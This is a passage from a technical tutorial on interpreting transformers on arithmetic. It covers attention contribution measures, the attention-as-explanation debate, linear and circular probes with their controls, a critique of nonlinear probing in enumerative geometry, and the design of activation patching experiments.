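A head multiplies each attention weight by a value vector, so a large weight on a short vector may add almost nothing to the head's output. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone. Length can also mislead, because vectors that point in opposite directions cancel when the head adds them.

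Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, take both into account. Write uⱼ for the value vector from position j after the head's output matrix, and oᵢ for the head's total output at position i. The contribution of position j is

$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij} \cdot \frac{\lVert u_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert} \cdot \cos(o_i, u_j)$$

that is, the attention weight times the relative length of the vector times its alignment with the output. The contributions sum to 1, like attention weights, but single ones can be negative.

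In a small example, the input is 36+27= with a start marker in front, and a head at the = position reads from three tokens. Two entries per vector are enough here.

| Token | Attention weight | Value vector | Weight × vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | 0.70 | (−0.2, 0) | (−0.14, 0) | −0.30 |
| 6 | 0.20 | (2, 1) | (0.40, 0.20) | 0.87 |
| 7 | 0.10 | (2, −2) | (0.20, −0.20) | 0.43 |

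The head's output is the sum of the fourth column, (0.46, 0). The 6 and the 7 supply this output and the start marker slightly reduces it, even though a map of the weights shows the head attending mostly to the start marker.

The start marker in this example is realistic, because language models often give the first token a great deal of attention. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Cunningham and Cirone found that in Llama-3.1-8B, attention weights explained only 5.5% of the variance in contributions to a layer's output when every token was included. Without the first token, the figure rose to 45%, and the product of weight and alignment explained 83%. The sink still affects the model's output. Its value vectors tend to point against those of other tokens, and the model's predictions got worse when Cunningham and Cirone shrank the sink's vectors to zero.

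They also compared the measures by deleting the value vectors of the tokens each measure ranked highest, excluding sinks, and recording how much worse the model predicted the text. In one test, the text consisted of school mathematics problems. In all four language models they tested, deleting the tokens with the largest contributions worsened predictions the most, and deleting those with the largest attention weights worsened them the least. Contributions take little extra work to compute from the attention weights, so there's rarely a good reason to use the weights alone.

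Even an accurately measured contribution comes from a position, which after the first layer can hold information from other tokens. To write c₂, the multiplication network's layer 2 heads read from b₀, b₂, b₃, c₀, c₁ and a # symbol. The layer 1 tables show that digits of the first number had already moved to those positions. The layer 2 heads can therefore use the first number without attending to its digits, and attention to # need not mean that the symbol itself matters. Tracing every such path by eye is not feasible in a model with dozens of layers.

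Finally, the rest of the network may not use what a head reads. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to copy strings of brackets, which it did with over 90% accuracy. Copying requires no communication between positions, and the network could do it through the residual stream. The layer nevertheless seemed to attend specifically to closing brackets, a pattern that was easy to describe but unrelated to copying.

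### Different patterns, same answers

Wen and colleagues mainly study the reverse case, in which a task requires information from earlier positions but the attention pattern shows no sign of it. They chose bracket strings such as [()], where every opening bracket needs a matching closing bracket in the right order, so ([)] is not allowed. After the prefix [(), the only closing bracket that can come next is ], because the round brackets are matched and the square one is still open.

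Wen and colleagues proved that a transformer matching brackets need not attend to the last unmatched opening bracket. Earlier researchers had seen transformers attend to that bracket. It is also what one would predict from the way programmers match brackets, which is to put each opening bracket on a stack and remove it when its closing bracket arrives.

Their theorem concerns a two-layer transformer whose first layer passes on only the type of each bracket and its nesting depth. Let S(x, y) be the attention score that the second layer gives bracket x when it reads from a closing bracket y at the end of the prefix. Under mild technical conditions, a network that predicts optimally at every length must satisfy, for every matching pair and for any two closing brackets y and y′,

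$$S(\text{open}, y) - S(\text{close}, y) = S(\text{open}, y') - S(\text{close}, y')$$

Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition. It lets the contributions of an opening bracket and its partner cancel out. The difference between their scores determines the ratio of their unnormalised weights, and if this ratio is always the same, fixed value vectors of suitable length can make the two contributions add up to zero.

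The proof that balance is necessary works by repeatedly inserting the same matched pair of brackets into a prefix. These insertions don't change which bracket is still open. If each copy left even a small remainder in the head's output, the remainders would add up until they outweighed the signal from the open bracket, and the network could no longer predict which bracket closes it.

The balance condition constrains only differences between scores, so a network can satisfy it by giving every position the same score, which makes both sides zero. A network with such uniform attention can still solve the task. "[" adds one vector, "(" adds another, and ")" subtracts what "(" added, so after "[()" only the vector for "[" remains. The value vectors and the MLP do this computation, and the attention pattern shows nothing about how the brackets match. The proof that balance is also sufficient uses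 an unusually deep MLP, with six layers. Wen and colleagues trained networks with attention fixed to uniform, and these reached over 99% accuracy.

A theorem about what is possible does not show what training produces, so Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on strings with two types of bracket and up to four levels of nesting. All the networks chose the correct closing bracket at least 97% of the time, but most of their second-layer attention patterns did not look like a stack. The researchers also compared networks trained from 40 random starting points by computing the sum of squared differences between their attention tables on one fixed prefix. The average was 2.20 with position information in the input and 2.27 without, whereas completely random tables would differ by 2.85.

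The variation between networks depends heavily on the architecture. It fell to 0.24 when the researchers fixed the first layer to pass on only type and depth. The ordinary networks had not learned the bracket rule exactly. On strings around 16 times as long as those in training, their accuracy was far from perfect, and lower the more they violated the balance condition. Some of the variation may therefore come from different imperfect shortcuts rather than different ways of implementing the same rule.

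The absence of a sensible attention pattern is not evidence that a network lacks the relevant information, and a pattern that appears with one random seed may not appear with another. Heads with readable patterns are also not necessarily the important ones. Wen and colleagues discuss two earlier studies that seem to disagree about this. In one, researchers disabled heads one at a time, and most of the heads whose removal did the most harm had no readable pattern. In the other, researchers removed heads gradually while the remaining ones adapted, and most of the heads left at the end had recognisable functions.

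### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers debated similar problems before transformers became dominant. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and keep a running summary. A single attention layer took a weighted average of the summaries at all the words, and the network used this average to make a prediction, such as whether a film review was positive. Researchers often coloured the words by attention weight and presented the result as the reason for the prediction.

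Jain and Wallace tested this in two ways. They first compared attention weights with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much deleting the word changes the prediction. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the agreement for film reviews was 0.34 for deletion and about 0.44 for gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. The gradient figure rose to about 0.67 when they replaced the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately. This difference reflects the mixing problem, since a recurrent network's summary at one word already contains information about its neighbours.

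They then changed only the trained network's attention weights. Randomly shuffling the weights often made little difference to the prediction. For each text, they also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while keeping the output within 0.01 of its original value, and often found weights that were almost as different as possible. In one negative review, the network's attention emphasised the word "waste", but alternative weights that emphasised "was" gave effectively the same prediction. In hospital notes of patients with diabetes, however, a few words were decisive, and moving attention away from them did change the output.

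Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison of rankings but criticized the second test. A network learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with all its other parameters, but Jain and Wallace had inserted arbitrary weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. The test was also easy to pass, because the output was a single number and an average film review has 179 tokens whose weights one can adjust to keep that number constant. And they argued that an explanation doesn't have to be the only possible one.

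They proposed stricter tests. The simplest was to train the network with uniform attention. On two news datasets its score hardly fell (from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of them), so these datasets could not show whether attention explains predictions. As they put it, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They also trained eight networks from different seeds to measure how much attention varies without any adversary. For negative diabetes cases it varied so much that the alternatives found by Jain and Wallace no longer seemed remarkable.

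For the most demanding test, they trained an adversary, a complete network that had to match the original's predictions on all texts while attending differently. They then imposed each network's attention weights on a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. If the adversary's weights were an equally good account of which words matter, they should have been as useful to the simpler network as the original's weights. The scores below are F1 scores, which penalise both missed cases and false alarms and have a maximum of 1.

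| Source of the attention weights | Film reviews | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.863 | 0.404 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.888 | 0.699 |
| Original network | 0.905 | 0.753 |
| Adversary | 0.700 | 0.503 |

The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter, and the adversary's contain much less. But on film reviews the adversary scored 0.905, matching the original, even though its attention differed from the original's by nearly as much as the measure allows. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that such results should worry anyone who treats attention as the one faithful explanation of a prediction. They conclude that whether attention explains a prediction depends on the kind of explanation wanted, plausible or faithful.

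Work on mathematical tasks usually aims for a faithful explanation of a single trained network. Whether another network could multiply with different attention doesn't affect the claim that the multiplication network stores a₂b₀ at the position of b₀. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary and Wen and colleagues' varied networks are relevant to a different claim, that transformers in general solve the task this way. Jain and Wallace test the narrower kind of claim more directly, because they shuffle the trained network's own attention weights and observe the output. But shuffled weights may put the network in a state that no real input would produce, and a changed answer is then hard to interpret.

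## Training linear probes and checking what they show

An attention pattern may suggest that information from both units digits of 36+27= reaches the = position, but it doesn't show whether the network computes the carry there. A linear probe tests whether the carry can be decoded from the activations at that position. Fitting one takes a few lines of code and usually a few seconds. Choosing a sensible target is harder, and ruling out uninteresting reasons for a high score is harder still.

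### Fitting a probe

Suppose the site is the residual stream after layer 3 at the = position and the target is the carry. For each of several thousand prompts i, the researcher stores the activation hᵢ at that site and the correct carry yᵢ.

They then split this data into training, validation and test sets. A random split is safe only if the examples are independent. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) probed activations at every token of language models' worked solutions. Tokens from one solution have strongly correlated activations, so Mehrafarin and Konstas divided the data by question into five parts and tested a probe on each part after training it on the other four.

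The probe itself consists of one weight per entry of the activation and an intercept b. The researcher chooses them to minimise

$$\sum_i \left(y_i - w \cdot h_i - b\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares. A positive λ gives ridge regression, which penalises large weights. The penalty is useful because activations have many entries. Llama 3 8B's have 4,096, so with 1,800 training examples least squares can usually fit any labels perfectly, including random ones, which makes the training score meaningless. The researcher picks λ on the validation set and reports the score on the test set.

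For a numerical target, the usual score is R², the share of the target's variance that the probe explains:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here ŷᵢ is the probe's prediction and ȳ is the average of the targets. R² is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that always predicts ȳ. It can be negative on held-out data, because a probe can be less accurate there than always predicting ȳ.

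If the target is a category, researchers fit a linear classifier and report its accuracy. Accuracy can mislead when one category is rare, so they then need another score. In one of the models that Mehrafarin and Konstas studied, only 17% of activations belonged to the class of interest, so a classifier that always answered "no" would have been 83% accurate. They reported the probability that the probe ranks a random member of the class above a random non-member, which is 0.5 for a probe that guesses at random.

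Repeating the procedure at every layer and position gives a grid of scores. In a model that predicts the next token, part of this grid can be used to check for mistakes, since no position can hold information about later tokens. At the 6 in 36+27=, for example, the model has not yet processed the 27. A carry probe there can still be right for 75% of sums by predicting a carry whenever the first number's units digit is 5 or more. A higher score would point to a mistake in the code or the data. A researcher who wants to report only the best layer should choose it on the validation set, because the highest of 32 test scores is partly due to luck.

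### The form of the target

Suppose a network places the digits 0 to 9 evenly around a circle, so that digit d has the coordinates cos(2πd/10) and sin(2πd/10). Nothing about the digit is missing from this code. The best linear prediction of its value is

$$\hat{d} = 4.5 - \cos\left(\frac{2\pi d}{10}\right) - 3.08\,\sin\left(\frac{2\pi d}{10}\right)$$

which gives these results:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
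|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 3.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 5.5 |

The squared errors sum to 30.1 and the squared deviations from the average to 82.5, so R² is 1 − 30.1/82.5, or about 0.63. The probe predicts the same value for 0 and 4. A linear probe measures position along a straight line, and no line through the circle puts the digits in order, because 9 is next to 0.

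Probes for the sine and cosine reach an R² of 1 on the same activations, and the angle then gives the digit. A ten-class linear classifier also identifies every digit correctly, because each digit is the outermost point of the circle in some direction. A researcher who probed only for the digit's value would have reported a moderate score, even though the activations encode the digit exactly.

The digit's parity is less accessible. Odd and even digits alternate around the circle, so no straight line separates them, and the best linear classifier for parity gets only 6 of the 10 digits right. A network whose later layers use parity would benefit from an extra coordinate that alternates between two values, which is a circle of period 2.

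### Circles and helices in language models

Language models seem to encode numbers roughly digit by digit. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2025) first examined the errors Llama 3 8B made when adding seven numbers. Most were exact multiples of 10 or 100. This makes sense if the model handles each digit separately, whereas a model that handled a number as one quantity with a little noise should produce answers that are off by 1 or 2.

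They tested this with circular probes. For each digit of a number, least squares finds a matrix with two rows that maps the activation to the digit's sine and cosine. The arctangent function converts these into an angle, which gives the digit. They fitted only the matrix. They trained on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000, tested on the other 200, and counted a number as correct only if every digit was correct. They also repeated the experiment with the numbers written in other bases.

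| Base | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 11 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 2000 (the whole number as one digit) | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The low scores in most other bases are a good control, because those probes had the same size and amount of training data. The last row is weaker evidence, because neighbouring numbers on a circle of 2,000 points are less than a fifth of a degree apart, so a probe could place every number approximately and still get almost none exactly right. The row shows that this code is too imprecise for exact arithmetic, but the models may well encode approximate size.

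Levy and Geva also checked whether Llama uses the circles. On prompts such as 375+0=, they flipped the activation along the two directions of one digit's probe, which should add 5 to that digit or subtract 5 from it, turning 375 into 325, for example. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10 to 15% of cases and came close in about half. A number chosen at random would be correct 0.1% of the time. The circles therefore affect the answer, but, as Levy and Geva concede, the model probably has other copies of the information.

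Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, ran the regression in the opposite direction and predicted the activation from the number. Their formula for the activation of a number a is

$$h_a = C\,B(a)^{\top}, \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]$$

with periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100 and a fitted matrix C. With one period this describes a helix, a circle that climbs as the number grows, and they use the name for the full version as well. They fitted it to the numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, an older language model with 6 billion parameters, and found similar structure in two other models.

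To test whether the helix captures the information GPT-J uses for addition, they replaced real activations with fitted ones and measured how much the logit of the correct sum rose. Real activations raised it by 8.34 and the helix by 7.21. The nine directions along which the activations vary most raised it by only 6.13, although they fit the activations better by construction. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. But the helix did worse than the nine directions on multiplication by 1.5 (5.16 against 6.65) and on integer division. The helix therefore describes well what GPT-J uses for addition but leaves out something it uses for other tasks.

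The digit circles and the helix overlap. On a circle of period 100, increasing the tens digit by one is a tenth of a turn, so a circular probe for the tens digit can succeed on a helix. Probe scores alone would therefore hardly distinguish the two accounts.

Later work found much the same code in many models. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared the number embeddings of eight language models from three families and found that the 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all of them. They also built a probe from sine waves with trainable frequencies, heights and offsets, and used it to identify numbers from 0 to 999 inside ordinary sentences. Because the waves define a place for every number, the probe can identify numbers missing from its training data, which an ordinary classifier with 1,000 categories can never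 do. In most of their tests, it identified more than 90% of these unseen numbers. In a small Llama model, a probe trained on one layer also worked on most of the others.

In their experiments, probes trained on arithmetic templates did well on arithmetic but poorly on ordinary text, while probes trained on ordinary text did well on both. Probes trained only on templates may therefore fail on other kinds of text.

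Periodic structure can also be present without being linearly decodable. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older recurrent network, on the same text. The LSTM's number embeddings had the stronger period-10 component, but linear probes for a number's last digit performed at chance in the LSTM. In the transformer, they scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

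They explain this with a simple construction that places each number n on a line at

$$e(n) = A\,(n \bmod 10) + B\left\lfloor \frac{n}{10} \right\rfloor$$

If B is tiny, all numbers that end in 3 sit close together and a linear classifier finds them easily. If B is large, the numbers lie in the order 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the last digit changes so quickly along that order that a linear classifier can do little better than guess. The strength of the period-10 component is the same in both cases because it depends only on A. It measures how far apart the groups of numbers with the same last digit are on average, but not how widely each group is scattered.

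### Controls

A probe may succeed because the target is easy to predict from the inputs alone, because the probe would do as well on any network with the same architecture, or because it has memorised the answers. Researchers test each of these explanations separately.

**Raw inputs.** The simplest control is to train the same probe on the inputs themselves, with one entry for each possible digit in each place. For the carry from the units column, one can work out the best possible scores by hand:

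| Information at the site | Best accuracy of a linear classifier | Best R² of a linear regression |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55% | 0 |
| One units digit | 75% | 0.33 |
| Both units digits, stored separately | 100% | 0.67 |
| The carry itself | 100% | 1 |

The R² limit of 0.67 holds for every way of coding the two digits separately. If the first digit is a₀, a carry occurs with probability a₀/10, and likewise for the second digit, so the best sum of two separate contributions has a variance of 0.165. The carry's variance is 0.2475, so the highest possible R² is two thirds. A probe can therefore reach 100% accuracy from copied digits alone, but an R² of 0.9 requires a step that combines the digits nonlinearly. Here the regression is more informative than the classifier, even though its target is only 0 or 1.

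The network may not have learned that nonlinear step, so researchers also probe an untrained copy. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gives an example from ELMo, a recurrent language model. A linear probe for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, was 96.6% accurate on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% accurate on an untrained network placed on top of the same word embeddings.

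**Shuffled labels and control tasks.** If a researcher shuffles the labels across prompts and retrains the probe, its R² on test data should be about 0 or lower. A higher score means test data have leaked into training. Shuffling can't reveal whether the original probe memorised a label for each token, because it gives the same token different labels in different prompts and so leaves no consistent label to memorise.

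Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks for this purpose. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it fixed wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn this task only by recognising words and remembering their labels. They defined

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A researcher could assign each number from 0 to 99 a random digit and train a probe to predict that digit from the activation at the number's token. If this probe is almost as accurate as one trained on the true units digit, the units-digit probe may only have memorized a digit for each of the 100 numbers.

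In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe on ELMo's first layer scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. A linear probe was almost equally accurate on the untrained network and ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on the second layer. On the untrained network, the probe probably relied more on recognising individual words.

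*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because the best model for one is a pure memoriser, which makes the task quite unlike the real one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that scored 74% on a control task, although the paper's other tests indicated that this method was the least able to learn a task by itself. The control relies on activations containing no information about the random labels, but an activation that identifies a word is enough to look up its label. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly one can transmit the labels given the activations, which penalises a probe that needs a lot of data or a complicated rule. Selectivity remains common, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, presents it as the baseline for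 judging probe accuracy.

*Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) uses a control that is probably better for mathematics. Jin and Rinard trained a language model on short programs that steer a robot across a grid, and probed it for the robot's intermediate states, which did not appear in the training text. They then retrained the probe on labels computed with different meanings for the commands. If the altered meanings are no harder to compute, a probe that simulates the program by itself should predict the altered labels about as accurately as the real ones, so any higher accuracy on the real labels must come from the model.

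To apply this to the carry, one could randomly renumber the ten digits and compute a false carry from the new values. The false carry is exactly as hard to predict from the raw digits as the true one, with the same limit of 0.67. If a probe scores 0.95 on the true carry and 0.67 on the false one, the network has computed something specific to addition.

**Unseen numbers.** Success on numbers absent from the probe's training data directly rules out a lookup table. Levy and Geva ran this test, as did Štefánik and colleagues. A failure is harder to interpret. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the main direction of variation in GPT-J's number activations jumps at 100. A probe for size trained on one- and two-digit numbers might therefore fail at 150 even though the model encodes three-digit numbers in an orderly way.

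**Smaller probes.** Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer of their nonlinear probe from 1,000 neurons to 10, which raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and barely changed its accuracy. Penalising large weights could also raise selectivity. Dropout, which randomly switches off entries during training, was the most popular remedy at the time but did not reliably raise selectivity. No nonlinear probe in their part-of-speech experiments was as selective as a linear one.

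### A nonlinear probe in enumerative geometry

One reason to use nonlinear probes anyway is that networks may store information in forms that no linear probe can recover. Hewitt and Liang found that nonlinear probes were clearly more accurate on a harder grammatical task, finding which word each word depends on. But they also point out that if an activation preserves all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any function of that input.

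Hashemi, Corominas and Giacchetto (2024), in *Can Transformers Do Enumerative Geometry?*, trained a transformer to predict ψ-class intersection numbers. These numbers describe the space of all algebraic curves of a given kind, and they appear in counting problems and theories of quantum gravity. Each one depends on a genus g (the number of holes in the curve, viewed as a surface), a number n of marked points, and a list d of n whole numbers that sum to 3g − 3 + n. Exact computation quickly becomes impractical as g grows. After training on cases up to genus 13, the network predicted higher-genus cases with an R² of 0.996 at genus 14 and 0.938 at genus 17.

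Mathematicians know how these numbers behave when g is large:

$$\langle d \rangle_{g,n} = \frac{2^n\,(m-1)!}{4\pi\,A^m\,(2d_1+1)!!\cdots(2d_n+1)!!}\left(1 + \frac{A\,\alpha_1}{m-1} + \cdots\right)$$

Here m stands for 2g − 2 + n, and the constant A = 2/3 controls the exponential part of the growth. The double factorial !! multiplies every second number, as in 5!! = 5·3·1. The coefficients α₁, α₂ and so on are polynomials that depend on the input, and they correct the formula when g is not very large. Hashemi and colleagues never gave the network this formula, and asked whether it had found the formula's components by itself.

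They probed the activation that the final part of the network turns into a prediction. For the first few coefficients, a linear probe reached an R² of 0.63 and a nonlinear one 0.98. For the growth constant, they tried 90 fractions with numerators and denominators from 1 to 10, excluding those equal to 1. The nonlinear probe again did better and was more precise. They conclude that the network has internalised the formula's parameters in a nonlinear form, and suggest that mathematicians could use such probes to guess unknown constants.

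The high scores don't support this conclusion, because the probe may have computed the coefficients itself. The network receives the genus g and the number of marked points n as inputs, and combines them with the rest of its information shortly before the probed site. Hashemi and colleagues also found that the activations there are arranged by g and n. A nonlinear probe could read n from the activation and compute a polynomial in n.

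A toy example shows the same gap between the two probes. Suppose a site holds only n, from 1 to 9, and the target is (n − 3)². A linear probe reaches an R² of 0.76, while a small nonlinear probe can get arbitrarily close to 1, even though the network never computed the square. A linear score of 0.63 also doesn't establish that a network uses a complicated code, since the circle of digits produced the same score with a code that two linear probes read perfectly.

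The growth constant is also 2/3 for every input, so a probe can predict it without using the activation. The targets therefore had to be quantities that vary between inputs, computed using the asymptotic formula. But with A = 2/3 and a large genus, that formula approximates the intersection number, which the network is about to output. An activation at this site therefore has to contain that number in some form. If a probe does best on targets computed with the right constant, this may only confirm that the network predicts well. One could also look for the constant without a network, by fitting the formula to the known intersection numbers.

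Hashemi and colleagues also intervened on the inputs, replacing one at a time with the corresponding input from another case of the same genus. Besides g, n and d, the network receives B, a table of coefficients from the recursion that generates the numbers.

| Input replaced | R² of the network's predictions | R² of the linear probe for the growth constant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| n | −12.6 | 0.52 |
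| B | 0.54 | −2.77 |
| d | −52.2 | 0.43 |

The experiment shows that the probe's output depends on B, which is a weaker claim than their inference that the growth constant is causally connected to B. The entries of B follow one formula for all inputs, and only the table's size changes, depending on 3g − 3 + n, so a wrong B may simply give the probe the wrong size. With the wrong B in the third row, the probe does far worse than guessing the average, while the network still predicts fairly well. This fits poorly with the idea that the network relies on the probed quantity.

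None of this proves that the network lacks the coefficients. The paper reports no probe on the raw inputs, no untrained network and no control task, any of which could have helped settle the question. The most useful test would be to train the nonlinear probe on invented polynomials with the same variables and degree but arbitrary coefficients. If it also reached 0.98 on those, the original result would not be evidence about asymptotics. The circular probes of Levy and Geva avoid this problem because their nonlinear step, from angle to digit, is fixed in advance rather than learned.

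### When a probe fails

A low score shows that this probe could not recover this target, in this form, from the examples it had, but the quantity may still be present. In Fu and colleagues' construction with a large B, every number has its own place on the line, so its place fully determines its last digit, even though linear classifiers can hardly recover that digit.

The choice of tool can also make information seem absent when it is present. Numbers above 999 take up several tokens in Llama 3, and Štefánik and colleagues tested how much of the earlier tokens they could recover from the activation at the last one. With TunedLens, a general-purpose tool that translates activations into predicted tokens, they recovered at most half of the number tokens, and none from more than two tokens back. Their sine-wave probe recovered the directly preceding token 99% of the time. But when they used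 it on days and months, all its errors fell on the first item of the list, Monday or January, and when they reversed the list, the errors moved to Sunday and December. They suspect that the probe cannot handle the value zero.

Mehrafarin and Konstas found that activations can be useful for steering a model even when a linear probe fails on them. They copied each activation from a worked solution into a run in which the model answers immediately, and labelled it by whether the answer was then correct. On questions about causation, a linear probe could not predict these labels for Qwen 2.5 7B (it scored 0.52, where 0.5 is chance). But when they averaged each of the two groups of activations separately for each question and used the averages to steer the model, it answered 86% of these questions correctly, up from 56%. The probe may have failed because the difference between the groups varies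 from question to question, which a single probe could not capture.

If no linear probe can find the carry at a site, that is fairly strong evidence that later components can't read it directly from there as a number, because attention heads and MLPs both begin by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix. They could still compute the carry from the digits. To make the failure convincing, a researcher needs to show that the same probe, with the same amount of data, succeeds on something that must be present, such as the units digit of the number at that position. The researcher also needs to try encoding the target as a value, as a set of categories, and as a sine and cosine.

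## Activation patching: the procedure and its choices

Researchers use activation patching to test whether a network relies on a carry that a probe has found. The method requires two prompts that the network answers correctly. The prompts should have the same number of tokens so that every site in one run has a counterpart in the other.

### Three runs and one number

Let the recipient prompt be 42+36=, with the answer 78, and the donor prompt 47+36=, with the answer 83. The researcher then

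1. runs the network on the donor prompt and stores its activations,
2. runs it on the recipient prompt and records the output,
3. runs it on the recipient prompt again, overwrites the activation at one site with the stored one, lets the network compute everything after that site as usual, and records the new output.

The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of 83 minus the logit of 78 in a model that has one token for each number. Suppose it is 4 in the donor run, −3 in the recipient run and 1.9 in the patched run. The normalised effect of the patch is

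$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{recipient}}}{LD_{\text{donor}} - LD_{\text{recipient}}} = \frac{1.9-(-3)}{4-(-3)} = 0.70$$

An effect of 0 means the patch left the logit difference unchanged, and an effect of 1 means it moved the logit difference all the way to the donor's value. Negative effects and effects above 1 also occur. If the network barely distinguishes the two answers, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio becomes unstable, so it is best to leave such pairs out.

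Repeating the third run for every layer and position gives a map of the patch's effect at each location. Two checks catch most programming errors. Copying the recipient's own activations into the recipient run should leave the output unchanged. Replacing the residual stream at every position of one layer should reproduce the donor's output exactly, because the later layers receive no other input.

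Most of the literature speaks of clean and corrupted prompts. The clean prompt has the answer that the researcher wants to explain, and the corrupted prompt is a variation that changes it. Either can be the donor. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, copy clean activations into a corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe both directions and stress that they answer different questions:

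| Name | Donor | Recipient | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising, or restoring | clean | corrupted | Is this activation enough to bring the answer back? |
| Noising, or removing | corrupted | clean | Does the answer depend on this activation? |

### Answers that belong to neither prompt

An effect of 0.70 shows that a site matters but not what it holds. The patched network's answer is often more informative. If the site holds only the carry, the network adds 2 and 6 to get 8 in the units column, computes 4+3+1=8 in the tens column, and outputs 88. If the site holds the units digit of the first number, the network in effect computes 47+36 and outputs 83. If the site is irrelevant, the answer stays 78.

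A result of 88 is informative because it is not the answer to either prompt. A patch that transfers the whole computation gives 83, and there is no reason to expect 88 from a patch that only damages the network. To produce 88, the network has to combine something from the donor with digits from the recipient, and the researcher can predict this number before running the experiment.

Even so, 88 doesn't prove that the site holds a carry. The table lists the alternatives for this donor and for another one, 27+36=63.

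| What the site supplies | Donor 47+36=83 | Donor 27+36=63 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the answer depends on | 78 | 78 |
| Units digit of the first number | 83 | 83 |
| Whole first number | 83 | 63 |
| Carry | 88 | 88 |
| Units digit of the answer | 73 | 73 |
| Tens digit of the answer | 88 | 68 |
| Rough size of the answer | 78 or 88 | 58 or 68 |
| Complete answer | 83 | 63 |

Patching from the first donor, like patching from 36+23= in the earlier example, cannot distinguish a site that holds the carry from one that holds the finished tens digit. A site that holds only the rough size of the answer might also give 88, because 78 and 88 are equally close to 83 and both end in 8. With the second donor, only a site that holds the carry gives 88.

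*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes an example of this ambiguity from patching a Llama model on two-digit additions. The carry seemed to emerge at the last token in the middle layers. But in these prompt pairs the carry correlated perfectly with the tens digit of the answer, and *MIB* concludes that the site probably holds that digit.

The logit difference between 83 and 78 can also miss a carry site, because a patch may raise the logit of 88 above both without changing the difference between them, so it is worth recording the logits of every answer in the table. If the network writes one digit at a time, the researcher has to let it write the second digit to distinguish 83 from 88, since both start with 8.

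Researchers have used the same design on larger problems. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), the recipient is 347+231=578 and the donor is 347+415=762, which has a carry. The patch replaces the activations of a group of neurons associated with the units digit. The answer should become 572 if these neurons supply only that digit, and 582 if they also supply the carry.

Multiplication allows a finer test because its carries take many values. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small multiplication transformer with carries from 0 to 30. If a site holds the carry and the patch lowers it by Δ, the answer digit d should become (d − Δ) mod 10. With a carry of 10 in the recipient and 5 in the donor, a 7 should become a 2. The experiment varied Δ and measured how often the digit followed the formula. A site that held only whether there was a carry, and not its value, would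 fail this test.

### Building the pair

One way to create the second prompt is to replace a token with a similar one, as in these examples. Another is to add random noise to the embeddings of the important tokens. Zhang and Nanda were the first to systematically compare the two methods, using noise three times as large as the standard deviation of the embeddings.

The choice between noise and token replacement changed the results. On prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", MLPs around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL appeared especially important with noise, but the peak effect was two to five times lower with token replacement. On a task about years, the two methods identified mostly different attention heads in GPT-2 small.

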